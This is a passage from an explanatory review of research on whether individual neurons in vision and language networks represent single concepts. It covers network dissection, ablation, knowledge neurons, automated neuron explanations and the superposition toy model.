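| conv3 | 384 | 247 | 54% |
| conv4 | 384 | 258 | 59% |
| conv5 | 256 | 194 | 71% |

Of the 1,376 units, 882 (64 per cent) were interpretable. This is a high share for a network not designed to be interpretable, but about a third of the units had no agreed description.

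The scores cannot establish N1 even for the other two thirds, because the method keeps only the best label for each unit. A unit that responds to two unrelated things can still count as a detector of one of them. In GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1), Bau and colleagues reported one unit that fired on horses and dogs, which are related, and another that fired on white ellipsoids and jets.

### Neurons against random directions

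In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) raised an early objection to reading single neurons, which was that any other direction would work just as well. Let $\phi(x)$ be the list of activations in a layer for image $x$. To read neuron $i$, a researcher looks for the images with the largest $\phi(x) \cdot e_i$, where $e_i$ is a vector with a 1 for that neuron and 0 for all the others. Szegedy and colleagues replaced $e_i$ with a random vector $v$, which mixes all the neurons.

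Szegedy and colleagues did this for a network trained on handwritten digits and for AlexNet. The top images for a random direction also seemed to belong together. One set of digits, for example, shared a loop at the lower left. They concluded that the "natural basis is not better than a random basis" for inspecting a layer. If that were right, the concepts that researchers had found in neurons would not be special. However, Szegedy and colleagues judged a few rows of images by eye and did not measure how well each direction matched a concept.

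In *Network Dissection*, Bau and colleagues quantified the comparison by multiplying the activations $f(x)$ of the 256 units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer by a random rotation matrix $Q$. Each new axis was then a mixture of all the old ones. The rotation loses no information, and the network's output stays the same if the next layer first applies $Q^T$. But the number of different concepts with a detector fell by 80 per cent, and smaller rotations produced smaller falls.

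Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) published an extended version, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, in which they repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two other AlexNets. The count fell in both. They also retrained the layers above the rotation to check that a network can learn from rotated activations. Accuracy was 51.7 per cent with the rotation and 51.9 per cent without it.

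The extended version also suggests why Szegedy and colleagues saw no difference. One random direction matched heads, and its top images looked highly consistent, but its overlap score across the whole dataset was lower than that of the best single unit. The top few images along almost any direction may well resemble each other. So the rotation experiment supports a weak form of N1, in which neurons match concepts much better than random directions do, but it also gives a reason to distrust N2.

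### Why the neurons' axes are special

Since the next layer can read rotated activations equally well, it is not obvious why training should line up concepts with neurons. The likely reason is the nonlinear function that produces the activations. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) shows this with a small network that compresses its input $x$ into $h = Wx$ and then reconstructs the input from $W^T h$. Rotating the hidden layer replaces $W$ with $OW$, where $O$ is a rotation matrix. The reconstruction depends only on

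$$(OW)^T(OW) = W^T O^T O W = W^T W$$

so, as in the residual stream, the rotation changes nothing and training has no reason to prefer one set of axes.

If the hidden layer is $h = \mathrm{ReLU}(Wx)$ instead, the rotation no longer cancels. Suppose $Wx = (1, -1)$. The ReLU turns this into $(1, 0)$. Rotating the vector by 45 degrees first gives $(\sqrt{2}, 0)$, which the ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating it back gives $(1, -1)$. The result depends on the choice of axes, which makes the neurons a privileged basis.

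If a neuron responds only to wheels, its ReLU can remove weak evidence for wheels and pass on strong evidence. No single ReLU can do this for a concept that lies along a diagonal between several neurons. This difference favors aligning concepts with individual neurons during training, but does not guarantee it.

*Network Dissection* found that the alignment also depends on how the network is trained. Batch normalization, which rescales activations during training, greatly reduced the number of detectors in AlexNet while slightly improving its accuracy. Bau and colleagues suggest that batch normalization makes it easier for training to rotate the axes.

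*On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) supports the idea that the axes matter. Applying random rotations inside a network raised its error about as much as leaving the layers up to that point untrained. But in the same study, networks trained from different starting weights did not develop matching sets of neurons, so a catalogue of one network's neurons may not apply to another, even if each network's axes are special.

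### Beyond the strongest activations

N2 requires the top images to be representative of what a neuron does. Gale and colleagues checked this for a unit in AlexNet that looked like a Monarch butterfly detector because 59 of its top 60 images showed Monarchs. Their data contained 1,241 Monarch images. The 1,182 outside the top 60 activated the unit less strongly, and 72 of them did not activate it at all. At the activation threshold that best separated Monarchs from other images, over 99 per cent of the images above the threshold did not show Monarchs.

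That last figure is weaker evidence against the label than it seems, because Monarchs were so rare among the 721,536 images. If a unit fired on every Monarch and on one in ten of the other images, 98 per cent of its detections would still be false alarms. But the missed Monarchs are a real problem for the label. Gale and colleagues conclude that the unit responds to some unknown feature that Monarchs have more often than other classes. That feature could still be a single concept, such as a certain wing pattern, so the result is stronger evidence against N2 than against N1.

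They also tested synthesized images. They showed people 100 for each unit and asked whether the images had an object, animal or place in common. At least 80 per cent of the viewers said yes for only 4.3 per cent of the units in the last convolutional layer and 3.1 per cent in the layer after it. For the output units, which stand for known classes, the figure was 59.3 per cent. They told viewers to answer no if the images shared only a colour, shape or texture, so these numbers underestimate how many units are interpretable. Some units seem to be mixtures. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) describes one for which synthesis kept producing a hybrid of a yellow dog and a bathtub, whatever image it started from.

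Synthesized images help people predict which of two photographs will activate a unit more. In an experiment reported by Borowski (2020) in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, people who saw synthesized images were right 82 per cent of the time, where chance is 50. They were more accurate, faster and more confident when they saw natural photographs instead. These accuracies may be somewhat inflated. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, identified a semantic confound in the procedure, presumably that people can match photographs by their subject without working out what the unit responds to.

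### Synthesized images that mislead

*Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) showed that a synthesized image can misrepresent a neuron's normal behaviour. The researchers added a small circuit to InceptionV1 that receives signals from a feather unit and a donut unit, and contains a classifier that distinguishes photographs from synthesized images. When the input is a photograph, the classifier blocks the donut signal, so the circuit's output unit responds to feathers. During synthesis, it blocks the feather signal, so the synthesized image shows a donut. The same method could scramble the synthesized images for the whole final layer while reducing the network's accuracy only from 69.1 to 68.7 per cent.

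Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a circuit, so they also tested the unaltered network. They synthesized an image for each class and compared the activations it caused with those caused by photographs. On their scale, 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes and 1 is the similarity between photographs of the same class. Synthesized images scored close to 0 against photographs of their own class through the first two thirds of the network, and their scores rose only in the last third.

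This is good evidence that synthesized images do not show how the network processes photographs. It is weaker evidence that the images suggest the wrong concept, since people can recognize a cat in a line drawing that looks little like a photograph of one. The test also used only final-layer units, whose concepts are known in advance, and not the hidden neurons that researchers want to identify.

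Geirhos and colleagues add a mathematical argument that applies to N2 more generally. Consider two neurons whose input is a single number between 0 and 1. Both have an activation of 0 when the input is 0 and 1 when it is 1. The first stays near 0 until the input is almost 1, whereas the second rises to nearly 1 straight away. An input of 1 activates both most strongly, but at 0.5 the first is almost inactive and the second is almost fully active.

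For neural networks in general, no method of predicting a neuron's activations from its highest and lowest points can guarantee a smaller worst-case error than always guessing the midpoint. Like the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues on heatmaps, this result rules out a guarantee that covers every possible network, and real neurons may be easier to predict. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using synthesized images to explore hypotheses rather than confirm them, and always combining the images with other methods.

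### Removing selective neurons

If the network relies on a neuron's concept, removing the neuron should do damage. This bears on N3, the premise that the concept also describes what the neuron contributes to the output. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested whether the most selective neurons are also the most important. They defined the selectivity of a unit as

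$$\frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{-\max}}$$

where $\mu_{\max}$ is its average activation for the class that excites it most and $\mu_{-\max}$ its average for all other classes. A unit that averages 3 for cats and 1 for everything else scores 0.5, and one that fires only for cats scores 1.

Morcos and colleagues then set one unit at a time to zero and measured how much worse the network performed. In a small network trained on handwritten digits, the rank correlation between selectivity and damage was only 0.095. In an 11-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, it was −0.428, so the more selective units tended to matter less. Early layers accounted for most of the negative correlation. In a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet, removing selective units was no more harmful than removing others. They warned that methods based on highly selective units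 might be misleading.

As they point out, they measured selectivity for classes, not features. A perfect curve detector would fire for wheels, cups and snakes, so it would score low on this index even though it represents one concept. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about N1.

In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) found that the correlation is also weak because average accuracy hides damage to single classes. They removed a unit that responded to beds from an AlexNet trained on 365 kinds of scene. Overall accuracy fell from 50.6 to 50.4 per cent, but accuracy fell by 23 points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. A 23-point loss in one of 365 classes lowers the average by only 0.06 points.

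For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. Picking the worst-affected of 365 classes exaggerates the effect, but the affected classes usually matched what the unit seemed to detect. Removing a waterfall unit, for instance, lowered accuracy on waterfalls, fountains and hot springs. Removing selective units reduced overall accuracy less than removing other units, as Morcos and colleagues had found, but it reduced accuracy on the worst-affected class more.

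In a 2020 study, Bau and colleagues removed groups of units from VGG-16. The four most important units for recognising ski resorts detected snow, mountains, houses and trees. Removing those four reduced accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes from 81.4 to 64.0 per cent, and removing the top 20 reduced it to 53.5 per cent, close to chance. When they kept only those 20 and removed the other 492, accuracy was 77.7 per cent. This is the best evidence for N3 in image networks, because the concepts these units detect also help explain what the network loses without them.

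Removing a neuron from a trained network can't show whether networks need class-selective neurons, because that network has already learned to use the neuron. In *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020), Leavitt and Morcos instead changed the training objective to encourage or discourage class selectivity. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) summarises their finding that networks do not need to learn class selectivity and that learning it sometimes makes them worse. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) adds that selectivity seems to matter during the first epochs of training.

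### Curves, cats and cars in InceptionV1

Unlike most of these studies, which applied one measure to many neurons, *Zoom In* by Olah and colleagues applied many tests to a few neurons of InceptionV1. Their best example is a family of curve detectors in an early layer. Each responds to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels in one orientation, and together they cover all orientations. Photographs that strongly activated a detector showed such curves, and those that moderately activated it showed less perfect curves or slightly different angles. As the researchers rotated a photograph, one detector gradually stopped firing and the detector for the next orientation started.

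The weights supported the same conclusion. Simpler curve detectors arranged along the curve excite each detector, and those with the opposite orientation inhibit it. *Zoom In* also reports that setting the weights by hand according to this description produced units that behaved much like the originals. *Curve Circuits* (2021) later compared the hand-set neurons with the originals on artificial curves and found that they responded similarly across a range of radii and orientations. Because these tests cover weak activations as well as strong ones, they support N1 much better than a set of top images could. Olah and colleagues still allow that a curve detector might occasionally fire for something else.

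Olah and colleagues also describe a neuron that violates N1. Unit 4e:55 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. The synthesized images contained whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, so they concluded that the neuron was not responding to a shared feature, such as a pair of round shapes that could be eyes or headlights. They call such neurons polysemantic. If two connected neurons have five meanings each, the single weight between them represents 25 possible connections, which nobody can interpret separately.

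A third example suggested how such neurons arise. One unit in a middle layer detects cars from windows at the top and wheels at the bottom. Olah and colleagues expected another pure car detector in the next layer, but the unit's connections seemed to spread the car feature over several neurons that mainly detected dogs. They called this superposition and proposed that it saves neurons, an interpretation that researchers reexamined in 2026.

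After thousands of hours of study, Olah and colleagues wrote that they believed most neurons, or in some cases other directions, were understandable. *Curve Detectors* explains that the proportion matters because researchers might be able to reverse-engineer a whole network if every neuron were meaningful and the connections formed meaningful circuits. The work on image networks had established that one concept describes some neurons well, but unit 4e:55 was already a counterexample to the claim that this is true of all neurons.

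## The search for single-concept neurons in language models

Years before Olah and colleagues described the curve detectors of InceptionV1, researchers found units in language models that seemed to track a single property of a text. These units made it plausible that premises N1 and N2 would hold for language as well as images. However, many later studies measured only what activates a neuron. Testing premise N3, that the same concept describes what the neuron contributes to the output, requires different experiments.

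### Cells for quotation marks and sentiment

The first examples came from LSTMs, recurrent networks with a list of memory cells that they update after every character or word. If $c_t$ is the list of cell values after step $t$, the update is

$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot g_t$$

where $g_t$ is new content, $i_t$ sets how much of it each cell takes in, $f_t$ sets how much of its old value each cell keeps, and $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry. This arithmetic treats every cell separately, so the cells form a privileged basis, much as the neurons of an MLP layer do. A single cell can also hold on to one fact about the text for a long time.

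Karpathy, Johnson and Li (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, trained LSTMs on *War and Peace* and the Linux source code, one character at a time, and coloured the text by each cell's value. One cell started high at the beginning of every line and fell with each character until the next line break. Others switched on inside quotation marks, comments in the code, or the parentheses after an "if". The quotation cell kept track of quotations over about 230 characters, although training had adjusted the network over stretches of only 100, so the cell had generalised beyond the examples it could have memorised.

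These observations show only what excites a cell, because the researchers did not change any cell to see how the predictions would change. In a blog post from May 2015, shortly before the paper, Karpathy estimated that only about 5 per cent of cells were interpretable and called many of the conclusions "slightly hand-wavy".

In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) found a more abstract example. They trained an LSTM variant with 4,096 units to predict the next byte of text in 82 million Amazon product reviews, without labels showing which reviews were favourable. When they fitted a simple classifier to the units' values, they found that one unit corresponded to sentiment. Applying a cut-off to that unit's value alone classified film reviews as positive or negative with 92.30 per cent accuracy, compared with 92.88 per cent using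 all 4,096 units.

They also tested the unit's effect on the output. Holding its value at 1 while the model generated text produced favourable reviews, and holding it at −1 produced unfavourable ones, though some of these included kind words. This bears directly on N3, but the evidence is a set of printed samples, not a count. The evidence for N1 is narrower than the accuracy suggests. The unit separates favourable from unfavourable reviews almost as well as the whole network does, but it may also respond to other things. The training text was also unusual, because so much of a product review depends on whether the customer is satisfied.

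### Neurons as keys and values

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, took the search to the MLP layers of the transformer, which hold about two thirds of its parameters. An MLP layer adds up one vector $v_i$ per neuron, weighted by the neuron's activation $m_i$. Geva and colleagues write the activation as

$$m_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(x \cdot k_i)$$

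where $x$ is the layer's input and $k_i$ is the row of the first weight matrix that belongs to neuron $i$. They call $k_i$ a key and $v_i$ a value, because the layer works like a soft lookup table. The better the input matches a key, the more of the corresponding value the layer adds. (The keys and values of attention are something else.) This description separates the two sides of a neuron neatly, since the key determines what excites it and the value determines what it does to the output.

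"Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories" studied a 16-layer language model trained on Wikipedia text, with 4,096 neurons per layer, and sampled 10 neurons from each layer. The researchers ran every prefix of every training sentence (the first word, the first two words, and so on) through the model and kept the 25 prefixes that activated each sampled neuron most. Graduate students then looked for patterns that appeared in at least three of the 25. They found at least one pattern for every neuron, and 3.6 on average. In the lower layers, the prefixes often shared only their last word, such as "substitutes". In the upper layers, they more often shared a subject, such as television shows.

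The patterns can overlap, so an average of 3.6 is weaker evidence against N1 than it looks. Geva and colleagues print the full annotations for only one neuron, and its two patterns are texts that end in the word "press" and texts about the news media. The lack of a control group is a more serious problem for N2. The researchers assumed that random texts would seldom share a pattern, but they did not ask the students to look for patterns in random texts, or in the top texts for a random direction.

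To interpret a neuron's value vector $v_i$, they multiplied it by the matrix the model uses to turn its final vector into token scores, which shows which tokens the neuron promotes. They then checked whether the top token was the actual next word in the text that activates the neuron most. This almost never happened in layers 1 to 10, but from layer 11 the rate rose, reaching 3.5 per cent. That is thousands of times the rate for random guesses (0.0004 per cent), which suggests that the text that activates a neuron is related to the tokens it promotes. For most neurons, however, the measure found no match.

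The measure is strict because it requires one exact word. It also assumes that early layers represent tokens in the same way as the last layer. Some neurons still fit well. One in layer 15 promotes "part", which was the next word in 92 per cent of the 50 texts that activated the neuron most, such as one ending in "owing in large".

Even a neuron with a clear value rarely determines a layer's output alone. A typical text activated between 10 and 50 per cent of the neurons in a layer. In at least 68 per cent of cases, the token the layer promoted most was not the top token of any of its neurons. Researchers still use the key-value description, and *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares such neurons with the learned features that had largely replaced them.

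### Knowledge neurons and what they know

In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) started from the model's output and looked for the neurons in BERT responsible for a given fact, such as that Dublin is the capital of Ireland. They gave the model several differently worded sentences with the answer left blank, and scored each neuron by applying integrated gradients to its activation instead of to the input, with zero as the baseline. For each wording, they kept the neurons that scored at least a fifth as high as the top one, then narrowed these to the neurons shared by most of the wordings.

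Dai and colleagues identified an average of 4.13 "knowledge neurons" per fact, out of 36,864 neurons in the model. The number is small partly because they adjusted the cut-off for each relation until the average lay between 2 and 5. Two facts about the same relation, such as two capitals, shared 1.23 knowledge neurons on average, while facts about different relations shared almost none. Some of the neurons therefore seem to be associated with the relation rather than the individual fact.

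Setting a fact's knowledge neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29 per cent on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31 per cent. Zeroing a similar number of neurons chosen for their high activation lowered it by only 1.5 per cent, which confirms that strong activation is a poor guide to a neuron's effect. It is less surprising that the knowledge neurons mattered, because the method selects neurons whose removal lowers this probability. Integrated gradients is complete, so a neuron's score equals the fall in the probability of the right answer when that neuron alone is set to zero.

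Testing which inputs activate the neurons provides a more independent check. Dai and colleagues collected sentences from the web and masked the answer where it appeared. The knowledge neurons' activation averaged 0.485 on sentences that mentioned both names in a fact, such as Ireland and Dublin, compared with 0.019 on sentences collected for the first name alone and −0.018 on random sentences. They also tried to change facts in the model by subtracting the old answer's embedding from the neurons' value vectors and adding eight times the new answer's embedding. The new answer became the model's first choice in 34.4 per cent of cases, and never when they edited random neurons.

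In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied the same search to grammar instead of facts. They looked for the neurons that make BERT choose "this" or "that" before a singular noun and "these" or "those" before a plural one, and found two, one for singular and one for plural. The search identified the plural neuron for every pairing of a noun with "these" or "those", and never for a singular pairing. Setting this neuron to zero also made BERT less likely to use other plural words, such as "both" and "several", that were not used in the search.

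If these neurons store knowledge, so do the grammar neurons that the same method finds in the same upper layers. Niu and colleagues argue that "knowledge" is the wrong word for both. Zeroing the plural neuron also made "scattered" less likely. That word usually goes with a plural noun, but it can go with a singular one, as in "scattered rioting", so the neuron seems to respond to which words tend to occur together rather than to the grammatical rule.

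The edits were also weak. Suppressing the number neurons reversed at most 5.2 per cent of the model's choices between singular and plural. In an evaluation that Niu and colleagues cite, edits to knowledge neurons succeeded in changing facts 1.66 to 47.86 per cent of the time, depending on the model and dataset. ROME, a method that rewrites the weights of an MLP layer, succeeds far more often but does not change related statements. After an edit that made GPT-2 XL name Rome as the capital of Canada, the model still linked Ottawa to Canada and Rome to Italy when a sentence began with the city.

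The neurons still have some effect. The plural neuron has a recognisable role on both sides, which is true of few other neurons in these studies. But a handful of neurons can shift the probabilities without determining the answer, as one would expect if a layer's output usually combines hundreds of neurons. *Identifying Multi-modal Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers via Two-stage Filtering* (2025) continues the search in models that take in pictures as well as text, and compares methods by how far they suppress the target knowledge and how much other knowledge they leave intact.

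### Four collections of text, four meanings

N2 implies that a neuron's strongest inputs reveal its concept wherever those inputs come from. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, tested this with sentences from four collections: Quora questions, two sets of Wikipedia text, and novels. BERT places a special token at the start of each sentence, and the token's final vector serves as a summary of the sentence. They took this vector for each of 624,712 sentences and called each of the vector's 768 entries a neuron.

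The Quora questions that most strongly activated neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs. In one of the Wikipedia sets, the top sentences began with a date and described an event, such as a pilot ramming a German bomber in 1940. In the top sentences from novels, characters took things out of coats and briefcases. Someone who looked at only one of these collections could have confidently given the neuron the wrong label.

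Pairs of annotators then looked at sets of ten sentences without knowing whether these were the top sentences for something or a random selection.

| Sets of ten sentences | Number of sets | Both annotators saw a pattern | Annotators disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top sentences for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Top sentences for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% |

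Random sentences rarely had a pattern, so the patterns were not purely imaginary. But they were as common for random directions as for neurons, and they changed with the source of the sentences. Each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections.

Bolukbasi and colleagues explain this mainly by how BERT arranges sentences in space. Similar sentences lie close together, and each collection occupies its own region. Suppose that sentences have only two coordinates. Quora has questions about songs at (5, 0) and about cooking at (2, 3), while Wikipedia has sentences about battles at (5, −8) and about football at (1, −6). The sentences with the highest first coordinate are about songs in Quora and battles in Wikipedia, and those with the highest second coordinate are about cooking in Quora and football in Wikipedia. Each direction appears to have a clear meaning in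 each collection simply because the sentences furthest out along it are close together and therefore similar.

The measurements support this account. A linear classifier identified a sentence's collection from its vector with high accuracy. The distances among the top sentences were also more like those between close neighbours for directions that the annotators considered meaningful than for directions without a pattern. Some of the remaining patterns probably came from the annotators, who differed widely in how readily they saw patterns.

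The vectors do contain some directions with a stable meaning. Bolukbasi and colleagues divided the sentences into five groups by a neuron's activation and counted how often each of 915 common tokens appeared in each group. Within a single collection of sentences, a token's frequency rose or fell steadily from group to group for 23 to 30 per cent of neuron-token pairs, compared with 1.7 per cent expected by chance. Only 1.9 per cent of pairs showed this pattern in all four collections, but practically none would do so by chance.

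This is strong evidence against N2 as a method, but weaker evidence about N1. The 768 entries are coordinates of the residual stream, not neurons in the middle of an MLP layer. The residual stream has no privileged basis, so there is no reason to expect its coordinates to be more meaningful than random directions. The study also looked only at what activates a coordinate, not at its effect on BERT's predictions. Its practical advice, to test an interpretation on several datasets, applies equally to MLP neurons.

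### GPT-4 explains GPT-2

Human annotators can handle a few hundred neurons, but even a model from 2019 has hundreds of thousands. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, handed the job to GPT-4. The procedure has three steps:

1. GPT-4 reads passages in which each token carries the neuron's activation, and writes a short explanation, such as "movies, characters, and entertainment".
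2. GPT-4 reads other passages, without the activations, and uses the explanation to guess the activation on each token.
3. The program compares the guesses with the neuron's real activations. The better they match, the higher the score.

OpenAI researchers used GPT-4 to explain all 307,200 MLP neurons of GPT-2 XL. OpenAI acknowledged that the "vast majority" of the explanations scored poorly. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI tests whether GPT-4 can explain the workings of AI*, the team singled out 1,000 explanations, or about one neuron in 300. Scores were lower when the model being explained was larger, possibly because neurons in later layers are harder to explain. Scores rose when GPT-4 revised its explanations after generating counterexamples, and when a more capable model wrote the explanations, but OpenAI found that even GPT-4 did worse than people.

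A neuron may score low because it responds to several things, because its concept is hard to put into a phrase, or because GPT-4 missed a simple answer. We therefore cannot infer from these figures what share of GPT-2's neurons satisfy N1.

A high score can also mislead, because it is essentially a correlation between predicted and real activations, which a few strong activations can dominate. Suppose that among ten tokens a neuron has an activation of 10 on "film", 2 on each of two unrelated words, and 0 on the rest. An explanation that predicts 10 for "film" and 0 for everything else has a correlation of 0.96 with the real activations, although it accounts for only one of the three tokens that activate the neuron.

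Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, set two stricter tests for the same explanations. The first requires the neuron to activate on all texts that refer to the concept and on no others. The neuron in the example would fail because of the two unrelated words. The second treats the explanation as a claim that the model uses the neuron to carry the concept, and checks this against the model's output. If a neuron carries the concept of a year, for instance, giving it the activation it has for a different year should change what the model writes next.

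Even the explanations that GPT-4 rated with the most confidence had high error rates in the first test and little or no causal effect in the second. Bills and colleagues had not promised a causal effect, and wrote that their method explains "correlations, not mechanisms". But a reader who sees a neuron labelled "movies" will probably assume N3, that the model uses the neuron when it writes about movies. Huang and colleagues also questioned whether ordinary language is a good medium for explanations and whether neurons are the right thing to explain.

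### Looking for neurons that match a known concept

Researchers can also start from a concept and look for its neurons. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) did this with sparse probing in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*. A probe is a simple classifier trained to detect a property of a text, such as whether it is in French, from a model's activations. A sparse probe may use at most $k$ neurons, so if a probe with $k = 1$ does well, a single neuron is enough to recognise the property. Gurnee and colleagues probed for more than 100 properties in seven Pythia models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and then examined the best neurons in more detail.

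Researchers looked in the early layers for neurons that respond to compound words, such as "social security", whose meaning differs from that of their parts. They found many neurons that seemed almost perfect, because they activated on the compound and hardly at all when either word was paired with a different one. On a larger body of text, however, each of these neurons also activated on many different unrelated phrases, and more strongly on some of them than on the compound.

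The model can still identify the compound by combining neurons. Suppose three neurons each activate at 1 on "social security" and at up to 2 on other phrases, but no other phrase activates more than one of them. Their activations sum to 3 for "social security" and at most 2 for anything else. When Gurnee and colleagues added the activations of three real neurons, the sum separated "social security" almost completely from all other combinations of tokens in their text. They interpret this as superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has neurons.

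One of these early neurons also shows how unstable a list of top examples can be for a true MLP neuron. In a sample of 300 million tokens, it activated on a wide mixture of phrases. In a sample of 10 billion, 16 of its top 20 examples came from German words that begin with "Schönhe". Someone who read only that second list would have thought the neuron represented one very narrow concept.

The middle layers fit N1 much better. There, Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that activated almost only in one context, such as French text, US patent office documents, or Go code. One neuron responded to the word "return" in Go but not in other programming languages. Because they recorded activations on every token, not just the highest ones, their results support N1 better than a list of top examples could.

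They tested how such a neuron affects the model's output by fixing it at zero and measuring the loss, which is higher when the model predicts the next token less well. In the smallest model, removing the French neuron raised the loss on French text by 8 per cent and left other text nearly unaffected. In the largest, removing one neuron raised the loss on French text by only 0.2 per cent. The smallest model has about 12,000 neurons and the largest about 524,000, so the larger model presumably has others that do similar work. The neuron's concept predicts which text the model will handle less well without it, but in a large model the neuron explains very little of how the model handles French.

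Gurnee and colleagues say that these neurons appear to have one meaning, but that proving it is extremely difficult. The French neuron also activates on French names in English text, and many of the code neurons don't activate on comments. Any random sample of text could miss a rare second meaning. One neuron seemed to detect the titles of scientific papers, with a score above 0.95 out of a perfect 1. But titles accounted for less than half of its activations, and the rest were on section headings. These hardly affected the score because headings are a tiny fraction of the text that isn't a title.

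The probes measure only what activates a neuron. For some neurons that activate on the punctuation at the end of a sentence, Gurnee and colleagues also calculated which tokens the output weights promote, much as Geva and colleagues had done. The neurons raised the probability of most tokens that begin with a capital letter, such as "However" and "Finally", and lowered that of most lower-case ones, which fits the end of a sentence. But the lower-case tokens they promoted most included "amazon" and "wordpress", which often follow a full stop in a web address, a use that the label "end of a sentence" would have missed.

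## Polysemantic neurons and the superposition explanation

Unit 4e:55 of InceptionV1 violates premise N1 because it responds to both cats and cars. Many of the early-layer neurons that Gurnee and colleagues examined in language models violate it too. Such neurons are called "polysemantic" because they respond to several things that seem unrelated. "Superposition" is the hypothesis that this happens because the layer represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features have to share neurons. Other causes can produce the same observation and call for different remedies, though researchers sometimes treat the two words as synonyms.

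### An observation and a possible cause

Polysemantic neurons are easy to find. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) cites two from the second-to-last layer of ResNet50, an image network. One activated strongly on lipstick and wild boars, the other on clock faces, tall ground-walking birds and combination locks. Researchers doubted that neurons were the right units of analysis before superposition became the usual explanation for polysemanticity. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) traces the observation of polysemantic neurons to 2016 and credits *Feature Visualization* with making it widely known. *Feature Visualization* showed a neuron that responded to two types of animal faces and to car bodies, and concluded that neurons are "not necessarily the right semantic units".

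A layer can have polysemantic neurons without any superposition. Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents two features, A in the direction (1, 0) and B in the direction (0, 1). Each neuron then responds to one feature. Now rotate both directions by 45 degrees, to about (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). Both neurons now respond to both features, but the layer still has only two features in two dimensions, and rotating the axes to match separates them perfectly. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, use this case to argue that superposition is a property of the features' directions, whereas polysemanticity also depends on the choice of axes. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* attributes polysemantic neurons in general to this freedom to choose axes, although it accepts that the nonlinear functions in MLP layers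 push features towards single neurons to some extent.

Every feature in a layer of neurons has to affect at least one neuron, so if there are more features than neurons, some neuron must respond to two or more. Superposition in such a layer therefore guarantees polysemantic neurons, although finding polysemantic neurons does not establish superposition. Superposition can occur without polysemantic neurons only where there are no neurons. The residual stream, for example, can hold more features than it has dimensions, but its coordinates are not neurons.

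### The toy model

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, researchers at Anthropic and Harvard asked whether training ever produces superposition. Nobody has a list of the features in a real network, so they made up the features themselves. Each input $x$ is a list of $n$ numbers, and each number is one feature. It is 0 with probability $S$, called its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network squeezes the $n$ features into a hidden layer with $m$ dimensions, where $m$ is smaller than $n$, and then tries to reconstruct them:

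$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^T h + b)$$

Column $i$ of $W$, written $w_i$ below, is the direction that represents feature $i$, and $b$ is a list of constants that training also adjusts. Training minimises the loss

$$L = \sum_x \sum_i I_i \,(x_i - x'_i)^2$$

where $I_i$ is the importance of feature $i$, meaning how much an error in that feature costs. A floppy-ear detector, for example, would be very important to a network that has to tell dog breeds apart.

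If two features' directions are not at right angles, activating one feature produces a false reading of the other. The researchers call this interference. In a version of the network without the final ReLU, the harm from interference always outweighs the benefit of representing an extra feature, so training keeps the $m$ most important features and drops the rest, however sparse they are. The ReLU changes this because it sets negative readings to zero, which makes some interference harmless.

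With the ReLU, the number of features the network keeps depends on sparsity. The researchers trained the network to compress five features into two dimensions. When the features were usually active, it kept the two most important ones at right angles. At 80 per cent sparsity it kept four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

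The trade-off is easiest to calculate for two features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, in one dimension, if we simplify each feature to be either on (1) or off (0). Let each be on independently with probability $p$, and let $h = x_1 - x_2$. The network reads the first feature as $\mathrm{ReLU}(h)$ and the second as $\mathrm{ReLU}(-h)$. Both readings are correct unless both features are on, in which case $h = 0$ and both are read as off. If the features are equally important, the expected loss is $2p^2$. Keeping the first feature and always guessing 0 for the second would give an expected loss of $p$. At $p = 0.1$ the losses are 0.02 and 0.1, so sharing the dimension is much better.

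Now let the second feature have importance $I$ while the first keeps an importance of 1. Sharing costs $(1 + I)p^2$ and dropping the second feature costs $Ip$, so sharing is better when

$$p < \frac{I}{1 + I}$$

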